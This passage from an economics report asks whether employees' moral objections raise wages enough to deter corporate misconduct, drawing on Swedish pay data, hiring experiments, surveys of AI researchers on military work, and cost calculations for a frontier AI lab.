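The rise in pay may also have causes other than conscience. The pay data include bonuses, and staff may have earned more because they worked long hours dealing with the aftermath. Some of the money may have been paid to stop people leaving, which would fit the theory well. The scores also combine all kinds of bad news. A firm that newspapers criticise for underpaying its staff might respond by raising their pay, which would look the same in the data as a premium for working at a disreputable firm.

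The 1.5% figure may understate the penalty for serious misconduct, because the researchers counted any rise in the score as bad news. A minor complaint to a regulator counted the same as a poisoned river, so the average could be small even if the effect of poisoning a river is large.

### The same job from a better employer

Responsible firms differ from other firms in many ways, which makes pay records hard to interpret. An experimenter can offer everyone the same job and change only what they learn about the employer. This removes differences in workers' ability and firms' profits, but it does not control what people conclude from the information.

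For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real data-entry company and advertised jobs on Craigslist, a classified-ads website, in 12 American cities. The advert mentioned pay of $11 to $15 an hour, and more than 1,100 job seekers took part. The researchers chose at random what wage to offer each person who replied and whether to present the company as socially responsible.

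The social message raised applications by about 25%. Raising the wage by 36%, from $11 to $15 an hour, raised them by about 32%. Hedblom and colleagues call the two effects comparable in their summary, but by their own figures the message had about three-quarters of the effect of the pay rise. If applications rise steadily with pay, the message was worth about $3 an hour, or 27% of the lower wage.

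That is much more than the Swedish gap, and it probably overstates how much pay people would give up. Applying for a short-term data-entry job takes a few minutes and carries no commitment. Someone who applies because the company sounds nice may still turn it down for a better-paid job, whereas the Swedish workers had worked for the lower wage.

The experiment is more informative about who applied. The social message attracted people who worked faster and made fewer mistakes. Using a statistical model of their work, the researchers estimate that recruits who had seen the message cost about 25% less per unit of output. On that estimate, a company with more than 411 such workers could spend $1 million a year on social programmes, about $2,400 per worker, and still save money. This supports Brekke and Nyborg's prediction that responsible employers attract better workers, although the paper also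 cites List and Momeni (2017), who found that such programmes led some employees to misbehave at work.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, measured the pay people asked for, which is closer to the quantity that matters in the theory. In the first of two experiments, an invented company recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. Each worker stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a minute of interpreting images. A random draw then set the payment, and only people who had said they would accept that amount could do the task. Workers who asked for more than their true minimum therefore risked losing the work and could not raise the payment.

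Workers who first read about the company's donations to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, against 15.8 cents for those who did not. After statistical adjustment, the difference was about 12%, but with 434 workers it was only marginally significant, so chance could plausibly account for it.

In the second experiment, which used larger sums, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers, and told some applicants that it wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. Those applicants bid $73 on average, 44% less than the others' average of $131. Only 79 people bid, and a few very high bids account for much of the difference. Without the highest and lowest 2% of bids, and with adjustments for the bidders' experience and other characteristics, the message lowered bids by about $33. The message also promised customers excellent service,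 which may have appealed to some bidders regardless of the company's social and environmental aims.

The start-up got these lower bids just by stating a good intention in three lines of text. If such a statement is enough to lower the pay people ask for, a company can pay less without changing its conduct, at least until its workers find out.

Burbano also asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they interpreted the charity message. Those who took it as a sign that the employer would treat them well asked for about 4 cents less than those who did not. Feeling good about the donations had no clear link to the pay they wanted. These are correlations, but they suggest that many people read charity as evidence of honesty, which even a completely selfish worker prefers in an employer. Randomising the message can't separate this self-interest from conscience, because the message itself creates the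 expectation of fair treatment.

*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which was run in Brazil with Catho, the biggest job-matching site in Latin America. In late 2022, 1,206 job seekers each rated 20 invented job adverts on a seven-point scale. They knew the adverts were not real, but they had good reason to be truthful because they also knew Catho would use their ratings to find them real vacancies. The researchers randomly varied the wage, the benefits and the description of the employer. Some adverts mentioned responsible practices or carried a certificate for them.

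Job seekers valued such a signal as much as an extra 426 reais a month, about 10% of their average pay. They valued it about as much as a private pension plan and about 60% as much as working from home. Colonnelli and colleagues also varied whether the advert described the firm as financially strong, to check whether people were just looking for a stable employer. That description made no difference to the ratings.

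They did less to separate responsible conduct from good treatment of staff. One of the three certificates was "Great Place to Work", and some of the statements about social practices concerned professional development. An applicant attracted by these is at least partly responding to a better job. Rating an advert is also easier than accepting a lower salary.

Applicants responded most strongly to environmental practices and to B Corp certification, which is for companies that meet broad social and environmental standards. Statements about governance, which covered bribery, corruption, lobbying and the protection of whistleblowers, came closest to a promise not to do wrong, but they had no clear effect on average. Applicants may have assumed that every firm claims to oppose bribery, or they may not have cared.

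In a separate survey of 1,067 Brazilian firms, 27% of owners named attracting and keeping talent as a main benefit of responsible practices, compared with 59% who named fit with the firm's values and 40% who named compliance with regulations.

### Who gives up the most

The 10% average in Brazil combines very different responses. Graduates, white people and those who called themselves liberal or moderate responded strongly to the signal, but it had no detectable effect on people without a degree, non-white job seekers or political conservatives. Age and sex made no clear difference. When Colonnelli and colleagues put their results into a model of the Brazilian labour market, they estimated that skilled workers valued responsible practices at about 16% of pay and unskilled workers at about 1%.

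*ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* (2025), by the same researchers, compares 18 features of a job and finds that people disagree most about responsible conduct. Nearly everyone, by contrast, agrees about pensions and medical benefits. *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* (Rauter, 2025) reports that white and politically liberal or moderate people responded most to environmental practices, while graduates responded most to governance. Promises about bribery therefore appealed to some people, even though they made no clear difference on average.

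This kind of disagreement makes it easy for workers to sort themselves between firms. A firm that needs warehouse staff can ignore responsible practices because most of its applicants won't ask for higher pay in return, but a firm that needs engineers or lawyers has to recruit from the group that cares most. In the model, when productive firms adopt responsible practices, skilled workers move to them and the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers widens by up to 4%.

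In Burbano's first experiment, the most reliable workers responded the most. Workers with a perfect approval rating on Mechanical Turk normally asked for about 7 cents more than the rest, but less than 1 cent more after reading about the charity donations. The message had no clear effect on the other workers. If this holds generally, a firm that engages in misconduct would lose its most valuable workers.

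The result for workers with perfect approval ratings is tentative because it depends on a small number of people. In the group that saw no message, only 79 had given an approval rating, and a minority of those had a perfect one. Burbano also suggests that self-interest could explain the result. Employers use the ratings to screen applicants, so a worker with a perfect record has more to lose from an unfair employer and more reason to look for signs of an honest one. In the second experiment, better-qualified bidders did not respond significantly more than others.

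The Swedish figures seem to count against the idea that only well-off people will give up pay for their principles. Near the bottom of the pay distribution, workers in green industries earned about 16% less than similar workers elsewhere, but near the top they earned only about 3% less. The gap was also largest among men with the least wealth. Krueger and colleagues treat these patterns as descriptive.

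Well-paid Swedes could care a great deal about working for a green employer and still give up little pay to do so. By the researchers' figures, the graduates in the data together spent about 60% of their working years in the greenest industries. Industries that need so many graduates cannot recruit only the most committed, and the last ones they hire may care much less. The same could be true of other highly paid staff. A small pay gap among such people would then reflect how many of them green employers need, and would be weak evidence of how strongly the most committed feel.

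Neither explanation helps much in understanding the people a particular firm depends on. Individuals' choices within one profession are more useful for that, and Scott Stern studied such choices by comparing the job offers that biologists had received.

### Good works and wrongdoing

All three research teams added something good to an ordinary job, and none told applicants that the employer had done harm. Their results show how much a firm gains by seeming better than average, but whether competition for workers restrains misconduct depends on how much a firm loses by being worse.

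The pay people give up to work for a good company need not be similar to the extra pay they require to work for a harmful one. Someone might take $45,000 instead of $50,000 to work for a company that gives to charity, and refuse to sell fraudulent loans for less than $100,000. Another person might be indifferent to charity and still refuse to lie to customers. The first amount can also be the larger one, if people enjoy working for an admirable firm but get used to a bad one. A company that pollutes can fund a charity to offset the higher wages its pollution would require. If applicants respond to the charity and never hear about the pollution, their preference for good employers makes the harmful business cheaper to staff.

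The Swedish industry comparison covers both ends of the scale. Krueger and colleagues divided the industries into fifths and compared each with the dirtiest.

| Fifth of industries | Pay compared with the dirtiest fifth |
|---|---|
| Second dirtiest | 4.8% lower |
| Middle | 5.6% lower |
| Second greenest | 7.9% lower |
| Greenest | 13.7% lower |

The large differences in pay between adjacent groups are at the two ends of the ranking. Workers in the dirtiest industries earn about 5% more than those in the next group, as one would expect if people wanted compensation for working there. But the dirtiest industries include oil, mining and chemicals, where work can be dangerous and profits high, so not all of the 5% can be attributed to moral objections. It is also a premium for working in a dirty industry, so a mine whose managers behave well probably pays much of it too, and would save little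 by behaving better than its competitors.

Of these estimates, only the rise in pay after bad news follows a firm's own reputation as it gets worse. In laboratory markets run by Schneider and colleagues, people asked for more pay to do dishonest work. Those results come closer to measuring an aversion to harm, but the participants were not choosing a career.

Some recent evidence comes from resignations rather than pay. *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026) reports Cornell University research that found workers were more likely to quit after their firm committed violations ranging from environmental damage to fraud. Departures rose faster when the penalties spanned several states, came close together or involved a new kind of violation. The pattern held across levels of seniority, education and income. This is quite unlike the Brazilian results, and may mean that wrongdoing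 repels many people who would not be attracted by an employer's good works.

Some of those who left may have been protecting their own careers. Repeated penalties in several states can be a sign that a company is in trouble, and an employee might leave before layoffs start or before the firm's name becomes embarrassing on a CV. The motive makes little difference to the employer, because replacing a worried employee costs as much as replacing an indignant one. But these workers were reacting to violations that the authorities had already caught and punished, not to hidden ones.

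## Do scientists and engineers accept lower pay for a mission?

In the late 1990s, employers that let early-career biologists publish their research offered them roughly a quarter less pay than employers that did not. This gap is far larger than the pay rise of under 2% at Swedish firms after bad news, and the biologists were specialists whom a research company cannot easily replace. But they gave up this money for a freedom they enjoyed. There is much less evidence that scientists and engineers give up pay to avoid harming other people. Most of that evidence comes from surveys in which AI researchers said what they would do about military work, with no salary at stake.

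### Several offers to the same biologist

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) gives two reasons why a company might let its scientists publish. Many scientists want credit from their peers, so they may accept lower pay in exchange for being allowed to publish. Publishing also gives a company's researchers earlier access to other people's discoveries, which can make them more productive. If they can bargain for a share of the resulting profit, their pay goes up. Letting scientists publish could therefore lower or raise their pay, depending on which effect is larger.

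Pay records can't settle whether scientists accept lower pay for a mission, because better scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money. Suppose an outstanding biologist could earn $100,000 at a secretive firm or $80,000 at one that lets her publish, while an average biologist could earn $60,000 or $48,000 at the same firms. If the outstanding biologist joins the open firm and the average one joins the secretive firm, pay records will show $80,000 at the open firm and $60,000 at the secretive one. The open firm will seem to pay a third more, even though it offered each biologist 20% less.

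Stern avoided the problem by comparing the offers that one applicant received at about the same time. The applicant's ability is the same across offers, so it can't explain why one is higher than another. Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs. He found them through four research institutions, two job fairs and a website where scientists posted their CVs. After he dropped people with only one offer and jobs outside research, he had 66 biologists with 166 offers, and salary figures for 123 of them. The average salary was about $62,000.

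| Comparison | Pay in offers that allowed publishing |
|---|---|
| All offers, ignoring who received them | 3% higher (could easily be chance) |
| Offers to the same person | 24% lower |
| The same, adjusted for promotion prospects, bonuses and stock options | 21% lower |
| The same, adjusted for the type of employer as well | 16% lower |
| The same, without academic jobs | 13% lower |

Stern gives the main discount as 25%. It disappears in the first row because employers would pay much more for some biologists than for others. For a similar job, a biologist at the 75th percentile could expect nearly 40% more than the median biologist, and one at the 25th percentile could expect nearly 40% less. Differences that large hide the discount unless the researcher compares what the same biologist could earn in different jobs.

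The journal *Management Science* published a revised version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* in 2004, and the finding still depended on comparing offers to the same person. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the discount in that version at about 20%, from 164 offers to 66 people. (An exact conversion of the estimate gives 17%.)

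These figures come from comparing only about ten offers that banned publishing with the other offers the same people had, because more than 90% of offers allowed it. A few secretive and unusually wealthy firms could therefore have produced much of the gap. Other measures of scientific freedom divided the offers more evenly. Just under half of the offers let biologists continue their current research, and those offers paid about 22% less. After Stern adjusted for promotion, stock options and type of employer, that gap fell to about 10% and could have been due to chance. Outside academia, the jobs with the strongest encouragement to publish paid about 20% less than those with the weakest. There is probably a discount, but it could be well below 25%.

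A discount of that size gives employers a good reason to respect what scientists want. Stern calculates that if salaries make up two-thirds of research spending, a firm that pays 20% less can employ nearly 15% more scientists of the same quality on the same budget. A firm that stopped its scientists from publishing would lose that advantage.

Some of the biologists may have accepted lower pay to advance their careers. Williams notes that publications show future employers how good a scientist is, so someone who accepts $12,000 less this year may earn it back in the next job. Stern adjusted for the chance of promotion, but that adjustment can't rule out this explanation. If this explanation is right, the employer's saving is also less secure, because the scientist it hired at lower pay is preparing to leave.

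### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

Stern measured the discount that employers could get in the market. In *The Price of Silence*, Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach instead asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would take for industrial research jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. For a scientist who wanted $80,000 with publishing and $95,000 without it, the price of publishing was $15,000. The prices varied widely, and some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

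In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) studied more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering and found that almost no amount of money would persuade some of them to give up publishing. But over a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would give it up without extra pay. Companies also recruit from the less committed part of the profession. In *A taste for science?*, a survey of over 400 doctoral students, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that those who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary.

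These results seem hard to square with Stern's. If a third of the candidates don't mind a ban on publishing, and only about a tenth of jobs have one, secretive firms should be able to fill their posts without paying extra. Ability may explain the difference. Candidates who rated themselves highly, or who trained at leading institutions, wanted a larger premium to give up publishing, and they expected higher pay even where a firm allowed it. A secretive firm has to pay that premium to hire them, but can avoid it by hiring less able scientists. Stern's postdocs had also stayed in academic research longer than the doctoral candidates, so they may have liked it more. Or his ten or so offers from secretive firms may have been unusual.

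If ability is the explanation, a company's best scientists have the most leverage over its policy on publishing. This resembles the Brazilian finding that graduates cared most about responsible employers, but it holds within a single profession, where everyone has a similar education.

### The difference between freedom and conscience

These scientists accepted lower pay mostly for their own satisfaction, which came from credit for discoveries and a choice of interesting problems. An employer can provide both while it harms outsiders. Suppose a pesticide maker lets its chemists publish and pick their own projects. If they accept 20% less pay in return, a pesticide that poisons rivers becomes cheaper to develop, and their attachment to science gives the company no reason to protect the rivers.

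The two motives do overlap. Sauermann and Roach (2014) found that people who published in order to contribute to society put a higher price on being able to publish. Freedom to publish can also restrain one kind of misconduct, hiding bad results. If the pesticide maker suppresses a finding that its product is toxic, it breaks a promise its chemists accepted lower pay for, and some of them will want more money or another job. AI labs that limit what their researchers may publish, as Google DeepMind has done, risk the same reaction. But chemists may object to censorship without objecting to the product.

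Stern suggested extending his method to professions with ethical codes. Researchers could test whether health insurers that put fewer restrictions on patients' care can pay doctors less, or whether law firms that do free work for the poor can pay lawyers less. Such studies would come closer to measuring what people will give up for the sake of others.

### What AI researchers said about military work

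AI researchers have answered more direct questions about harm, mainly in surveys about weapons conducted between 2019 and 2021. These surveys are dated because they predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and many of the people who build today's models had not yet joined the industry.

In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 people they emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. Each respondent considered two of three military uses of AI and said how strongly they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on them. Those who were opposed then said what they would do if their own organisation took on such work.

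The following spring, Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed people in industry for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020). They emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and got 160 replies, a response rate of 4%. They asked whether people felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding. About 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

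Aiken and colleagues also described to each respondent an imaginary contract that their employer might bid for. They assigned the contracts at random, so differences in the answers should reflect the project and not the people. The humanitarian contracts were for using machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief. The battlefield contracts were for using augmented reality headsets to make soldiers more effective.

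| Type of work | Survey | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Zhang and colleagues | 58% strongly opposed |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | Zhang and colleagues | 20% strongly opposed |
| Military logistics | Zhang and colleagues | 6% strongly opposed |
| Headsets for US combat | Aiken and colleagues | 42% willing to work on it |
| Weather prediction for relief in the US | Aiken and colleagues | 86% willing to work on it |
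| Weather prediction for relief abroad, with allies | Aiken and colleagues | 81% willing to work on it |

Only 19 to 27 people read each imaginary contract, so the 42% represents eight people out of 19. The gap between humanitarian and battlefield work was still too large to attribute to chance. The low response rate is a bigger worry, since people with strong views may be more or less likely to reply than others. When Aiken and colleagues removed references to defence and security from the invitation, the response rate did not discernibly change.

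The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021 and received replies from 1,178 software engineers, a response rate of 1.1%. In a later comparison of the two surveys, CSET reports that most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that at least a third of respondents at each of three large software companies disliked lethal uses. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* discloses that the Pentagon paid for the research. RAND asked whether people were comfortable with a use, which is a weaker test than asking whether they would work on it, because an engineer may build a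 weapon despite feeling uneasy about it, or approve of it but not want to work on it.

Even if every answer was sincere, a company could staff most of these projects. Suppose it has 500 AI engineers, 42% of them would work on the headsets, and the project needs 40 engineers. The company would have 210 willing engineers and no reason to pay any of them extra. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, the most common response to a battlefield contract was to avoid working on it, and a manager can handle that by assigning someone else. Public protest and resignation were among the least common responses.

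Many workers who would object to a project would not know they had a reason to refuse it. Only 17% of Aiken and colleagues' respondents said they always knew who funded their projects. The researchers counted 63% as working for a company that had held a Defense Department contract since 2015.

The desire for interesting work can also draw people into military projects. When Aiken and colleagues asked about the benefits of working on them, respondents most often chose interesting problems. The most common drawback was discomfort with how the department might use the work. An employer with a harmful contract can therefore compete for talent by offering more interesting technical problems, without changing what the technology is for.

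### Refusing in a survey and refusing an offer

In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. This figure includes people who would only threaten to resign, which is much less of a sacrifice than giving up a salary. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to be academics, and a professor whose university has no plans to build weapons can promise to resign at no risk.

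At Google, the protest against Project Maven produced roughly one known resignation for every 300 signatures. This isn't a fair test of the 31%, because Maven did not fire weapons and management gave way before most of the signers had to decide whether to leave. But it shows that we can't assume everyone who objects will leave.

None of these surveys specified a salary. A researcher who refuses weapons work in principle might accept it at double the pay, or when a visa depends on the job. In Stern's study, by contrast, biologists had formal job offers, and those who turned down the highest-paying one gave up actual income.

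Surveys can also miss people who have already refused. Someone who would never work on weapons may have turned down defence contractors years ago and so never had to threaten to quit. Aiken and colleagues asked 72 people whether concerns about the Defense Department had ever affected their decisions. Some said they had, most often in choosing an employer or a project. Those were real choices, but the respondents did not report how much pay they gave up.

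Whether an employer can reassure people who object also depends on why they object. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of the public in nine countries, measured opposition to lethal autonomous weapons on principle separately from opposition based on consequences such as civilian deaths. An engineer who objects because of civilian deaths may stay if tests show that the weapon is accurate. One who objects on principle to machines making lethal decisions won't be swayed by the tests, but may accept a contract that keeps a human in control. Zhang and colleagues' questions about support and resignation do not distinguish between these objections, so the 31% probably includes some people whom a company could win over with small concessions.

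Stern's method could provide better evidence if someone applied it to engineers with offers from both military and civilian employers. Even then, the result would need careful interpretation, because Aiken and colleagues' respondents also disliked the department's paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing. An engineer who asks for 20% more to work on a classified weapon may be objecting mainly to the secrecy.

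## When does losing workers cost a firm more than restraint?

When workers object to a company's business, the harm to the company depends less on how many object than on whether it can fill its posts without them. It may be unharmed even if most of the workers in the labour market object, as long as the rest are enough to fill its posts, but five specialists it can't replace can sometimes stop a project.

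### A majority that costs nothing

In a hypothetical town with 100 suitable workers, 40 do not mind a firm's harmful business. The other 60 would want extra pay to work there, ranging in steps of $1,000 from $1,000 a year for the least bothered to $60,000 for the most bothered. The average extra pay across all 100 workers is $18,300 a year, which looks like a serious problem for the firm.

A firm that needs 40 workers pays none of the extra wages that objectors demand. It hires the 40 people who don't mind its conduct at the normal wage, and could still do so if the objectors doubled their demands or refused to work there at all.

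A firm that needs 60 workers but can find only 40 who don't mind its conduct has to recruit the 20 objectors who mind least. The most reluctant of these 20 wants an extra $20,000 a year. If everyone gets the same pay, all 60 get that extra amount, which costs the firm $1.2 million a year. Only $210,000 of this compensates workers for their objections. The rest goes to people who would have come for less, including $800,000 to the 40 who didn't mind.

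A firm that bargains with each worker privately could pay less, in principle only the $210,000. But once staff learn that objectors earn more, everyone has a reason to object.

When one firm gives up harmful work, its competitors can staff theirs for less, because they all draw on the same willing workers. In *Compensating Differentials*, a set of lecture slides on Rosen's model, each firm has its own cost of removing whatever workers dislike about the job. A firm removes it if that costs less than the wage premium, and otherwise pays the premium. Say three firms in the town each need 20 workers, and giving up the harmful business would cost them $5,000, $15,000 and $50,000 per worker. Together they need 60 workers, so the premium is $20,000, and either of the first two firms would gain by stopping. But if the $5,000 firm stops, the other two need only 40 workers and pay no premium, so the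 $15,000 firm carries on.

### Ten people who can do the job

Suppose only ten people can do a key job, and eight of them object. A firm that needs two people can hire the two who don't object, without paying extra. A firm that needs five must also recruit three objectors, who want an extra $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000 a year. If it pays all five equally, each gets the extra $300,000, which adds $1.5 million a year in total.

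That is 15 times the premium per person in the larger pool, but the total is only slightly higher than the $1.2 million the other firm paid for 60 workers. Small teams are cheap to buy off even when each member asks for a lot, and a company with a valuable product would readily pay that total.

Scarce workers have leverage when more pay won't change their minds. If the other five objectors refuse at any salary, the firm can hire at most five people, and a project that needs six can't go ahead. In the pool of 100, five such refusals would make almost no difference, because the firm could hire others.

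Even then, the firm may be able to train a sixth person or redesign the work. If training takes eight months and each month of delay costs $2 million, the refusal costs the firm $16 million. The firm would give up the harmful part of the project to avoid that loss only if that part were worth less than $16 million.

### A break-even calculation

The same reasoning can apply to a frontier AI lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The calculation below uses a hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million per year. That cost is plausible. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year.

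The lab's researchers cost $1 billion a year, so each 1% of extra pay costs $10 million.

| Premium | Where the figure comes from | Cost to the lab per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Pay at Swedish firms in years of bad news | $15 million |
| 5% | Swedish men who moved between greener and dirtier industries | $50 million |
| 8% | All Swedish men, greenest industries against the rest | $80 million |
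| 25% | Biologists with offers that allowed publishing | $250 million |

The Swedish figures come from Krueger and colleagues, and the last figure comes from Stern. None concerns AI researchers. All but the 1.5% are wage discounts for something people liked, used here as stand-ins for the extra pay they would demand for something they disliked.

Project Maven is a useful comparison because its value is public. The contract was worth $9 million at first and was expected to grow to $250 million a year. Every premium in the table is larger than $9 million. At a 20% profit margin, the larger contract would earn $50 million a year, the same amount a 5% premium would cost. The lab would therefore be better off financially dropping the larger contract if its researchers wanted an 8% premium, but keeping it if they wanted 1.5%.

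This assumes the lab has to pay the premium to all 1,000 researchers. If 40 willing people can do the work and nobody else asks for more money, the premium is zero and the lab keeps even the $9 million contract.

All of these sums are tiny compared with a large lab's revenue. Anthropic's run rate, a year's revenue at the current pace, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that pace, a $250 million premium is just over one day's sales. But a lab that turns down one contract gives up only that contract's revenue, so its total revenue shows that it can afford the premium, but not whether the contract is worth paying it.

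Total profit has the same weakness. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion for the quarter. A 25% premium would take around 3% of that profit, and whether a company accepted the loss might depend on how good the contract was.

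### The cost of a month's delay

Delaying a new model could cost a lab far more than any of these premiums. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion during October, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). If a new model raised a lab's annualized revenue by the same amount, each month of delay would cost the lab a twelfth of that, or about $830 million in sales.

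Only part of that is profit. At an 11% margin the loss is about $92 million, but the margin already subtracts research and other costs the lab would still have to pay during the delay, so the real loss is probably larger. October's growth may also not have come from a new model, and Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). A range from $92 million to $830 million is about as precise as these figures allow.

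A delay can also cost a firm more than the sales it misses in the meantime. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models had fallen behind competitors' in practical use. Customers who switch then may not come back. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, to fall due by the end of 2030. That averages about $9 billion a month, and many of the payments will be due whether or not the next model is ready.

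A lab that wants to continue business that some of its workers object to can pay those workers more, replace them, or let them leave and accept a delay. It has a financial reason for restraint only if the cheapest of these options costs more than the profit from that business.

If delaying the main model costs $92 million a month, the low estimate, a delay of a little over two weeks would cancel a year's profit from the contract that earns $50 million a year. At the high estimate, two days would be enough. A few researchers who could hold up that model, and whom no pay rise would satisfy, would have more leverage over the contract than the whole staff asking for a 1.5% raise.

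Resignations that cause no delay cost the lab much less. If replacing a researcher costs $1 million, 50 would have to leave to cancel the year's profit. Over Maven, there was about one known resignation for every 300 petition signatures. At that rate, a petition signed by all 1,000 researchers would lead to three or four departures and cost the lab $4 million at most.

The calculation changes when the dispute is over releasing the model itself. If researchers want the lab to wait a month for more safety tests, restraint itself causes the delay, and the lab loses between $92 million and $830 million. Waiting would be less expensive only if the lab would otherwise have to pay a wage premium of more than 9% to 83% for a whole year, depending on the size of the loss. Workers are therefore much better placed to stop a side contract than to slow down the main product.

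Restraint can also cost a firm more than the business it gives up. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" terms, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, whichever side wins in court. A lab that expects such a reaction needs a much stronger reason to refuse a contract than a lab that expects to lose only the contract's profit.

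### What people charge for immoral work

The larger premiums in the calculation come from people who gave up pay to do something good, whereas Schneider and colleagues measured the pay people demand to do something bad. Their figures here come from a May 2024 working paper; the *Review of Economics and Statistics* has since published the research.

The researchers had students rate how immoral they considered 20 industries, including tobacco, weapons, gambling and lending. Because the researchers' own choice of industries might have favoured their theory, they also asked research assistants who did not know the study's purpose to pick 50. They then compared the ratings with hourly pay in the Swiss Labour Force Survey for 2010 to 2016. The table shows how much pay rises with each standard deviation of perceived immorality. A standard deviation measures how far a typical industry is from the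 average.

| Who chose the industries | Who rated them | Extra pay per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 177 students | 14.8% |
| Research assistants | 45 students | 7.4% |
| Research assistants | 303 people broadly representative of Swiss adults | 9.1% |

These estimates control for workers' age, experience and managerial duties, the employer's location, and the industry's size and sales. On the lab's $1 billion payroll, they would amount to $74 million to $148 million a year. But lending and banking were among the industries the researchers expected people to call immoral, and banks may pay well because they are profitable or hire able people. Schneider and colleagues accept that industries differ in ways other than immorality that could explain some of the gap.

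Their laboratory markets avoided this problem because the harmful and harmless jobs took the same effort. In the first experiment, 240 people competed for work in groups of six. A hired worker advised a stranger on which of ten options to choose. In the harmful job, the worker had to recommend the one option that paid the stranger nothing and took a child's malaria treatment away from a donation to UNICEF. The worker also had to claim that this option would save the most children. All six people in a group could see one another's photographs and who had taken the job.

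Harmless work ended up paying close to 2.90 Swiss francs a round, and harmful work paid about 2.6 francs more on average. The gap widened over the 15 rounds, even though the people who refused harmful work could see others earning the higher wage.

Before the market opened, everyone had a chance to lie about a die roll for money, at other people's expense. Those who lied for gain later offered to do the harmful job in 91% of rounds, and the rest in 62%. About a fifth of the more honest group stayed out of every round, even though they could have asked for as much as 50 francs. This is some evidence that a minority will refuse at any price, though nobody actually offered them 50 francs, and the amount they gave up was closer to five.

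Their refusals also reduced the harm. The harmful markets filled about 1.2 fewer jobs per round because some simulated employers valued the work at less than the pay workers asked for. As in the break-even calculation, the least profitable harmful business stopped first.

The second experiment, with 354 people, prevented this by filling four jobs in every round no matter who refused. A worker in the harmful job chose a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans and moved money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which lobbies against gun control. The harmful job paid 0.95 francs in the last five rounds, 59% more than a matching job in which workers told the truth and moved the money the other way.

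People did not accept lower pay for that beneficial job than for a neutral one. If the same were true of careers, wrongdoing would cost an employer more than good works would save it, and the wage discounts that good employers get would understate the pressure on harmful ones. However, the Swedish pay gaps suggest that people do accept lower pay from some good employers, and how people choose over a few francs in a laboratory may not predict how they would choose when a salary is at stake.

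### Who takes the jobs

In a given round, people who had lied for gain were more likely than the rest to get the harmful job, by 27 percentage points in the first experiment and 21.5 in the second. The groups did not clearly differ in how often they got harmless or beneficial work, so the liars were not simply keener to earn money.

Several days before the first experiment, the participants had also rated how willing they would be to work for 26 organisations, including the Red Cross and the cigarette maker Philip Morris. Those who later lied were more willing than the others to work for organisations that a separate group considered immoral.

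Much of the premium therefore goes to the people who need it least to accept the job. When an objector refuses a harmful job, everyone who takes it may earn more, including those with no objection. The firm still bears the cost of the higher pay, but that pay makes it more attractive to people who are comfortable with what it does.

### After the objectors leave

When a worker leaves, the firm's next harmful decision can cost it less. Suppose a lab has 200 researchers who object strongly to weapons work, and half of them will leave if it accepts a weapons contract. If each departure costs $1 million, the lab would lose $100 million, so a contract that would earn $60 million isn't worth taking.

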